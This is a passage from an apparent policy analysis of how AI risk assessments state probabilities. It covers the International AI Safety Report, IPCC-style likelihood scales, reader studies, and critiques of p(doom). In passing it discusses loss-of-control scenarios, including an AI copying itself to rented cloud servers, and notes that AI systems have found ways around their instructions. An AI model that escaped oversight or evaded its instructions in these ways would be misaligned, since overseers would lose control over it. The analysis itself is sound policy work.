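One forecast given without a range was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve at least 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The forecast was for easier problems, so it was almost certainly too low. With only a median, policymakers cannot tell whether the experts had thought such rapid progress nearly impossible or merely less likely than not.

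Even where there is a trend to extrapolate, the figures can be hard to use. In the key findings on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few paragraphs later, they put the growth at roughly 3,000-fold if the present trend continues until 2030. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, which gives 125-fold growth over three years and 3,125-fold over five. A minister who read only the key findings would expect about a 25th as much growth as one who read both passages.

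Ranges also widen quickly when growth compounds. After four years, a twofold annual gain becomes 16-fold, while a sixfold annual gain becomes almost 1,300-fold. Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper end would let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. That is closer to the result of twofold or threefold annual gains, so it seriously understates the upper end of their range.

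### Four futures without probabilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplied the report's four scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems can do some tasks that take people hours, but they make many mistakes and need a lot of help. If progress slows, they are useful assistants. If it continues, they complete many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at all kinds of mental work.

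Each scenario comes with an explanation of how it could happen and a historical comparison. Progress might stall because investment falls or larger training runs bring smaller gains, much as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960. It might accelerate because AI contributes heavily to its own development. The comparison here is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. Governments can use these explanations to see how much the possible futures differ and to decide what to watch, which they couldn't do from a probability alone.

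But the report calls all four scenarios plausible and says there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. "Plausible" has no lower limit, so it could describe a 2% chance or a 40% one. A finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fourth scenario needs some idea of how likely it is. Forecasters can put at least rough probabilities on such scenarios, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did for its own three.

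### How the report words loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others view them as "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because the harm could be so severe.

In that phrase, "likely" could mean 1% or even less, since even a small chance of extinction would merit attention. Elsewhere in the report the word has its everyday meaning, as when Bengio and colleagues write that energy bottlenecks "will likely not prevent" the growth of computing power this decade. In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a chance of at least 66% in both places, which for the first phrase is far higher than the experts claim.

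"Plausible" also changes meaning, depending on whose judgment it expresses. In the section on capabilities, it expresses the report's own judgment of the four scenarios. In the section on loss of control, it expresses the judgment of "some" experts about human extinction, and other experts disagree. The report doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view.

The section gives three conditions for a loss of control rather than a probability. AI systems would need the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues state without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities, but add that they are improving in relevant areas. They trace most of the disagreement among experts to the three conditions. This helps regulators, who can restrict AI systems' access to power grids or cloud computing without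 settling the overall odds. Bengio and colleagues say the probability is missing because researchers have done little detailed threat modelling or estimation of the uncertainty.

The first edition, published in January 2025, covered the likelihood of losing control "within the next several years" and described three groups of experts. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because of the severity. The 2026 summary of expert opinion gives no time period and no longer lists the experts who thought loss of control likely as a separate group. A reader can't tell whether opinion shifted during the year or the writers chose a shorter description. If both editions had used a scale, the comparison would have been easy.

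The 2026 report grades evidence informally. According to its introduction, some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The IPCC makes much the same distinction with its confidence scale, but grades each finding.

### The UN panel and the British risk register

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes its work in the IPCC's terms, as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. However, the executive summary of its preliminary report does not use the IPCC's scales for expressing uncertainty. The summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability or time period.

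Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN scientific panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That statement would be true whether the chance of such harm was one in a million or one in two. Shein's (2026) headline, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, changed it to a warning that AI could cause such harm, though her opening paragraph kept the point about guarantees.

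The panel does give a range for one trend, reporting that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This seemingly narrow range leads to very different projections. Over four years, a task length of half an hour would grow to about 58 hours at the slower rate (a little over a working week for a person) and about 2,000 hours at the faster one (roughly a working year).

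The 2023 edition of Britain's National Risk Register placed the likelihood of a reasonable worst case for each risk in one of five numerical bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These bands suit rare disasters much better than the intelligence scales do, because three of the five lie below 5%.

AI itself has no band. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the register and the classified assessment behind it treat AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than a separate emergency. The assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

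The time limit probably excludes more AI risks than the likelihood limit does. Even under slow progress, the Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%. Spread over four and a half years, that is nearly 20 times the minimum likelihood. A disaster that experts expect only in the 2030s would fall outside the two-year limit, however likely it was.

### Planning when nobody agrees on the odds

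Mengesha and colleagues doubt that ranking AI risks by likelihood can work. They note that pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that those preparing for it failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. They propose testing a government's capabilities against a wide range of scenarios. For example, officials might imagine that an AI model has copied itself to rented cloud computers, and ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need.

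To keep the set varied, they describe each scenario by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each of four kinds of crisis. They then rate how much each government capability would help in each scenario. In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules they tried. If that result held up, a government could start building those capabilities before anyone agreed on the odds. But they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so it is too early to rely on the ranking.

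The method states no probabilities, but it implies them by giving every scenario equal weight when it counts the share in which a capability helps. The choice of scenarios therefore affects the answer. Mengesha and colleagues mention an American planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards that threat.

### Would an IPCC-style scale suit AI?

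Bommasani, who also helped write the 2026 report, argues that AI policy needs a process for reaching scientific consensus, and suggests that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should run it. He sees the IPCC's calibrated terms as a way to report disagreement honestly without forcing people to agree. He responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided by saying that climate scientists were too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what to measure.

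Thin evidence doesn't necessarily prevent assessments of AI risk from using the IPCC's terms, because IPCC authors can give a finding low confidence without assigning it a likelihood. However, readers may take "low confidence that AI will escape human control" to mean that it probably won't. Authors could avoid this by first stating what the experts estimate and then explaining, in a separate sentence, how weak the basis for that estimate is.

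The speed of AI development makes the IPCC's procedure harder to copy than its vocabulary. The IPCC takes five years or more over an assessment, and a similar process for AI would produce grades for systems that developers had already replaced. But the International AI Safety Report could define "likely" in its next edition without any government's permission. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could do the same in its next annual report, which will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

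The most serious objection to seeking consensus is that it may play down extreme outcomes. Bommasani acknowledges that IPCC reports often favour expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, over extreme ones, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. On existential catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics (0.1%) and concerned group (25%) could both accept the IPCC's term "unlikely", so a summary using it would be accurate but almost useless. The British register's bands would separate the two estimates, placing 0.1% in the lowest band and 25% at the top of the second highest. A report that gave both bands, and the number of experts who chose each, would not need the two groups to agree.

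## What readers take from words, numbers and ranges

A published scale is useful only if readers take its words to mean what its authors meant. Psychologists have tested whether they do for the climate and intelligence scales, mostly on members of the public. They have also tested whether people stop trusting a figure once they learn how uncertain it is, as officials and scientists commonly fear.

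### How readers turn words into percentages

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants used a slider to mark the probability they thought it was meant to convey, then gave the lowest and highest probabilities that would fit.

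One group saw only the words, and a second could click a button to see the IPCC's definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term. The table compares the first two groups with the last two.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
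| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Adding the range reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's band from 53% to 41%. It also helped people tell the terms apart. Without it, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability.

Budescu and his colleagues worried that readers would underestimate climate change, because they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than was intended. The same tendency to read these phrases as weaker than intended makes rare catastrophes seem more likely. If a report called a 5% risk of AI catastrophe "very unlikely", people who read the phrase as these volunteers did would imagine a risk several times as large.

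Clumsy wording may partly explain the 33% for "very unlikely". To get enough sentences with negative terms, the researchers reversed four sentences, so that one said it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But they did not reverse the other two "very unlikely" sentences, and they found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a similar result from a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma, covering the study for the news site SciDev.Net in 2014, give the success rates as 27% with the words alone and 40% with the range in brackets.

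Most people missed a range printed in front of them, which seems odd. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some participants may have let their own opinion of the event affect their answers, even though the instructions asked only what the authors meant.

He also suggests redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. When his team derived new bands from American answers and applied them to the British and Australian samples, about 40% of readings matched, compared with 26% for the IPCC's bands. The readings were the same in both cases, so new definitions would help only if authors also changed which word they used for a given probability.

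In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test of the American intelligence scale with 924 people, just over half of them Australian. They measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5–20% and a participant answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when participants saw only the words and 66% when the sentence included the official range in brackets.

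Definitions helped far less when readers had to click a link or hover the mouse pointer to see them. Few people look up a definition if it takes any effort. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the multinational climate study opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

Whether a probability is worded positively or negatively also affects what people infer. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can both describe a 5% chance, but "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants in which people took negative wording as a sign of weaker scientific consensus. An official could therefore take "extinction is unlikely" to mean that experts disagree, even if they all agreed on 5%.

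### The authors don't agree on the terms either

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, put similar questions to scientists who contributed to the reports of the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle. Of these, 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Respondents gave a numerical range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence.

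| Phrase | Authors' ranges that fell within the IPCC's band |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Authors gave wider ranges when they saw "medium confidence", and both ends moved towards 50%, although under the IPCC's rules the confidence grade should not affect these ranges. The widening explains part of the drop in accuracy, since a wider range is less likely to fit inside a fixed band. The shift towards 50% suggests that many authors also treat a confidence grade as softening the likelihood, which makes a rare event seem more probable.

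Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with half of the engineers. AI assessments draw on computer scientists, economists, lawyers and security specialists, who would probably also differ in how often they followed a new scale for AI.

Readers may not know which claim a confidence grade applies to. *Medium confusion*, a 2014 Future Earth commentary, cites an IPCC sentence containing two claims, that the warming needed to trigger tipping points is uncertain and that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The sentence ends with "medium confidence", which could apply to either claim.

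### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Readers can doubt a number, such as an unemployment figure, and still trust the people who produced it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in both the numbers and their sources in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a trial on the BBC News website.

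In the first experiment, 1,122 participants each read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a point estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third instead saw a verbal caveat that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the point estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the caveat. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. The range had no statistically significant effect on either kind of trust, while the caveat lowered both.

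The pooled results of all four experiments show the same pattern. Each effect below is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Effect compared with a point estimate alone | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
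| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range would have about a 54% chance of trusting the number less than a randomly chosen reader who saw the point estimate alone. The chance would be about 65% for a reader who saw the caveat, and 50% if there were no effect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to verbal warnings. In the first experiment, people who saw the range learned that the unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5%, whereas people who saw the caveat had to guess how wrong it might be. It is reasonable to trust a number less after a vague warning.

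The third experiment used a much wider range. Its 1,200 participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and some also read that the true fall lay between 17,000 and 215,000. Adding this range barely changed trust in the number, but trust fell by about half a point when the text gave the range without the central figure. Writing "±99,000" lowered trust by a similar amount in this experiment but not in the next one, so the notation probably matters less than this result suggests.

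Adding the word "estimated" didn't affect trust or make people think the figure was uncertain, so press officers who write "an estimated 5%" to convey doubt probably fail to do so.

The width of a range also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In the second experiment, some participants saw a range twice as wide as the original, and others saw one half the width. The researchers suggest that without context, people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. If that holds for AI risk, readers might see little difference between "1% to 9%" and "0.1% to 25%", though the second leaves the size of the risk far less certain.

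In the BBC trial on 15 October 2019, visitors to a live news story read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The analysis covered 1,531 readers who answered a short survey. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw the bare number, with an effect of 0.19. The range did not measurably change their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

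This is good evidence that an editor can add a range to a news story without upsetting readers. But the volunteers were unusually well educated and already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7. The BBC also did not test the explicit caveat that had reduced trust online. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, found that a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source.

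Some advocates of openness argue that people will trust an institution more if it admits what it doesn't know. Van der Bles and colleagues found no sign of that in any of their experiments. So the case for publishing a range has to rest on the better decisions it allows.

### How far the results apply to officials and AI risk

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on how officials or legislators interpret AI risk figures. The experiments on ranges and trust used members of the public, and most studies of specialists looked at people who write assessments, such as the IPCC authors. Wintle and colleagues also describe research in which Ho and colleagues asked a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts what probability words meant to them, then checked the results with another small group in Britain.

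Specialist training may not help much. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, still varied in their interpretations as much as other people did when the context changed.

The IPCC has only weak testimony that policymakers, its real audience, understand its terms. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of its summaries, told SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But the volunteers in Illinois didn't object either, and people who misread a word usually don't realize it, so a lack of objections doesn't show that readers understood.

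Evidence is especially limited for very small probabilities. The slider in the Illinois study was 11.5 centimetres long, so the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction would have been less than half a millimetre from the end. No participant could have reliably distinguished it from 0.1% or 1%. The "1 in X" experiment by Karger and colleagues suggests that format could matter much more at this end of the scale, but it tested how people state probabilities, so the result may not apply to how they read them.

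AI risk estimates also lack a track record. The Office for National Statistics publishes labour-market figures every month, so its readers have some experience of how reliable they are. Van der Bles and colleagues chose to study facts about the present, and they acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. Their ranges came from data, whereas a range for AI catastrophe usually records disagreement or a forecaster's own doubts, so readers could reasonably trust it less.

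### Whether policymakers want a single number

The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude". One of his examples comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. In March 2010 it predicted, without giving a range, that health reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years, although the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond.

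Manski retells a story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range, and Johnson answers that ranges are for cattle and he wants a number. Many analysts assume all politicians feel this way. Manski thinks giving them a single number leads to worse policy, because a government that sees one predicted outcome tends to plan only for that outcome. If it saw how much the outcome could vary, it might try several policies on a small scale and expand the ones that work. He has urged the budget office to publish intervals.

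The anecdote about Johnson is poor evidence of what officials generally want, but there are others like it. Barack Obama reduced the conflicting estimates before the bin Laden raid to "50–50". The Speaker of New York's City Council was annoyed when AI companies would not quantify the worst-case risk, but nobody offered her a range and she did not say she would reject one.

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier of intelligence on Iraq's weapons that supported the case for war. The official inquiry later found that the original, secret assessments had expressed uncertainty that the dossier removed or left unclear, as van der Bles and colleagues describe in their earlier review. One reason was that the government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy.

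A US Senate committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had failed to explain the uncertainties to policymakers accurately or adequately. Politicians may therefore ask analysts for a clear answer and later blame them for leaving out the doubts. For an agency that estimates AI risk, putting the range in writing can help protect it from that blame as well as serve the public.

### Quoting one end of a range

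Scientists have the opposite worry about opponents of a policy, who may use an admitted range as a reason to do nothing. One IPCC author told Kause and colleagues that people often use uncertainty statements to "fully dismiss the findings of IPCC reports". Budescu and his colleagues wrote that some critics of the IPCC used uncertainty as an excuse to reject its conclusions altogether. These are the impressions of people close to the dispute, and neither group counted how often this happens.

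A wide range makes selective quotation easy. If a report said that expert groups put the risk of existential catastrophe between 0.1% and 25%, a campaigner could accurately quote "as high as 25%" and an AI company could accurately quote "as low as 0.1%". This doesn't always happen. The British politicians who repeated Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate kept both ends of the range but distorted the event it referred to.

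One end of a range can be more misleading than the other. In the earlier ransomware example, the expected annual loss had a 90% range of $1.4 million to $73 million and a mean of $21 million. Quoting only the top would overstate the mean by a factor of about 3.5, while quoting only the bottom would understate it by a factor of 15. When a range is this lopsided, selective quotation helps people who want to play down the risk more than those who want to exaggerate it.

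The evidence appears mixed on whether readers' political views affect how they respond to uncertainty. In their fourth experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave migration statistics to 1,050 people chosen to represent the British population. Those who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but adding a range or a caveat affected them much as it affected everyone else. However, the researchers also cite a study in which Americans' beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced how they interpreted numerical ranges on those subjects.

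Both results can be right, because the British experiment measured how far people trusted a figure, while the American one measured where in the range they thought the truth probably lay. A legislator could trust a report and its authors completely and still assume that the true risk is at whichever end of the range suits her party. Printing a central estimate would at least make that assumption easier to spot.

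Leaving out the range would not stop a determined opponent from arguing for delay, because they can quote a sceptical expert directly. But an opponent who cites the range should have to show that research is likely to narrow it soon and that waiting would do little harm.

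## Whether a probability is the right thing to report

Some critics think estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction are not worth reporting, even with a range, and want governments to disregard them. Andrew Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep the estimates but have policymakers ask experts two further questions.

### The case against extinction estimates

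In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the political principle that a government owes people a reason when it limits their freedom. A forecaster's number is not a reason, they argue, unless someone can explain where it came from. Their example is a restriction on releasing open AI models, which outsiders can run and modify. The people and companies who would lose by the restriction could fairly ask for evidence of the danger.

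The most familiar evidence for a probability is a record of similar cases, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of comparable drivers. Using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

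A good theory can help estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent physics, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

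Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success on questions such as elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something as different as extinction, and that nobody can score an extinction forecast in time to use the result. They call estimates based on neither past cases nor a theory "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

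Policymakers may also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Their objection is limited to existential risk. In the 2026 preface they write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. They also want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development.

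### What a forecaster's record can show

Forecasters now have a partial record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are known. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

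This record doesn't help a minister choose between estimates of extinction risk, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But the record also weakens their advice that anyone who must use an estimate should prefer the superforecasters', because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

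Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same except that he never goes below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show, on one standard scoring rule, that the first forecaster is better. So many are needed mainly because the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference.

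A test using only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so the test can detect overestimation on this scale. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

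Cosmos Institute objects that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong. The objection is fair for middling estimates but less so for extreme ones. If humanity survived to 2100, that would favour an estimate of 5% over one of 95% by 19 to 1, but an estimate of 1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1. Either way, the evidence would come too late for a government deciding now.

Smaller AI disasters could provide evidence about larger ones sooner. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Using small disasters to learn about large ones resembles the asteroid method, except that small and large asteroid impacts come from the same physical process. An AI system that deliberately seizes power may have little in common with a software error that kills a thousand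 people, so success at predicting such errors would be only weak evidence about seizures of power.

### The reply that rough estimates are still reasoned

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024), a reply published on the legal site Lawfare, argues that experts have a basis for their extinction estimates. They can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with human ones, and that it then wipes people out. Each step has precedents. Machines already beat champions at chess and Go, AI systems have found ways around their instructions, and human dominance has raised the extinction rate of other species to 100 to 1,000 times its historical level.

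Two people could accept all these precedents and still disagree widely. One might assign the three steps probabilities of 80%, 40% and 30%, which multiply to about 10%, while the other assigns 50%, 10% and 5%, which multiply to 0.25%. The method lets critics dispute a particular step, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but it doesn't give the public a reason to prefer 10% to 0.25%.

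Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10% chance to extinction or its equivalent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, this was true for only one wording of the question, and only by a small margin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race, instead cites the survey's 38% figure for an "extremely bad" outcome. The next survey found a bare majority, so the claim is now roughly true, but the majority's answers are still guesses without a method behind them.

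Tokson argues more convincingly that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise odds. He recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If AI could kill everyone, a policy that prevents this is better under maximin than one that doesn't, whatever the odds.

Maximin avoids arguments about probability, but taken literally it would also justify huge spending on defence against aliens. Tokson avoids this problem by applying maximin only to "nontrivial" risks. Deciding which risks are nontrivial takes at least a rough probability, so the approach still relies on an estimate, though a less visible one. It also assumes that regulation makes the worst case less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk,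 though a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can know this if the future is so hard to predict.

Another reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, comes from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus. It points out that "negligible" and "a range of possible estimates" are also claims about probability, and that nobody can check them until someone says how small the risk is or what the range includes. The philosopher Carissa Véliz faces a similar difficulty in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), where she says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" but also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth.

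In the Metaculus manager's example of why numbers help, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand. The second had expected such an attack, so raises the estimate only to 10.2%.

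Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, gives an attack a 1% chance, and says they would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the original estimate. Given the first two numbers, the estimate after an attack can be no higher than one in 10,000. A reader can find this contradiction because the beliefs are numerical, but could not have found one if the person had moved from "negligible" to "worrying".

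### When different estimates lead to the same decision

A reader commenting on an article by Hanania argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance both call for much the same response, cutting the risk by several orders of magnitude. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats precautions as justified even if there is only a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive.

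Whether the difference matters depends on the cost of the response. A simple example is a response that would halve the probability of an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion but leave humanity alive.

| Probability of the disaster | Expected saving | Worth $50bn? | Worth $400bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5bn | No | No |
| 2% | $100bn | Yes | No |
| 17% | $850bn | Yes | Yes |

The reader is right about the cheaper measure but not the more expensive one, and someone who believes the probability is 0.1% would reject both. So the exact probability matters most for costly measures such as halting AI development, for which Narayanan and Kapoor demand the strongest justification.

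Extinction makes the calculation harder because some people consider the loss of all future generations almost infinitely bad, so any probability above zero would justify any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes belief in God rational. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts only people now alive and calculates that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives on average if they could reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This figure is the same whether the starting risk is 2% or 17%, but it depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't show.

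A p(doom) may also assume that governments will probably adopt the policy under discussion. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% without new rules and 2% with them, and is 90% sure that governments will adopt them. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. A minister who found 3.8% tolerable and dropped the rules would face a risk of 20%. The minister needs the two conditional forecasts rather than the overall figure. Readers raise versions of this problem in comments on Hanania's article and on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a single extinction probability can be informative when such assumptions, the period, the evidence and the definition of the outcome are clear.

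Even an accurate probability can leave out what a government most needs to know. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Likewise, a 10% risk from terrorists using AI and a 10% risk from AI escaping human control would need different defences.

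### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn thinks a single probability hides the difference between having evidence that a catastrophe will not happen and having little evidence either way. He proposes using measures from evidence theory, which the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That gives the jury a Belief of 80% that he is guilty. The other 20% is ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right person. Plausibility is the sum of Belief and ignorance, so the Plausibility of Mustard's guilt is 100% until someone produces evidence in his favour.

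Lohn gives the example of a die with one star, two blanks and three hidden faces. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, since the observer knows of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, since only two faces are definitely blank. The probability is 1/3 if the hidden faces have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N).

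The same probability can come from very different triplets. The table applies this to the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group (25%) and its sceptics (0.1%).

| Group and possible triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 25% | 99.85% |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

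In the last two rows, the groups have the same Belief in catastrophe although their probabilities differ 250-fold. They would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. If that were true, a government could learn more by looking for evidence that AI is safe than by hearing the case for catastrophe again.

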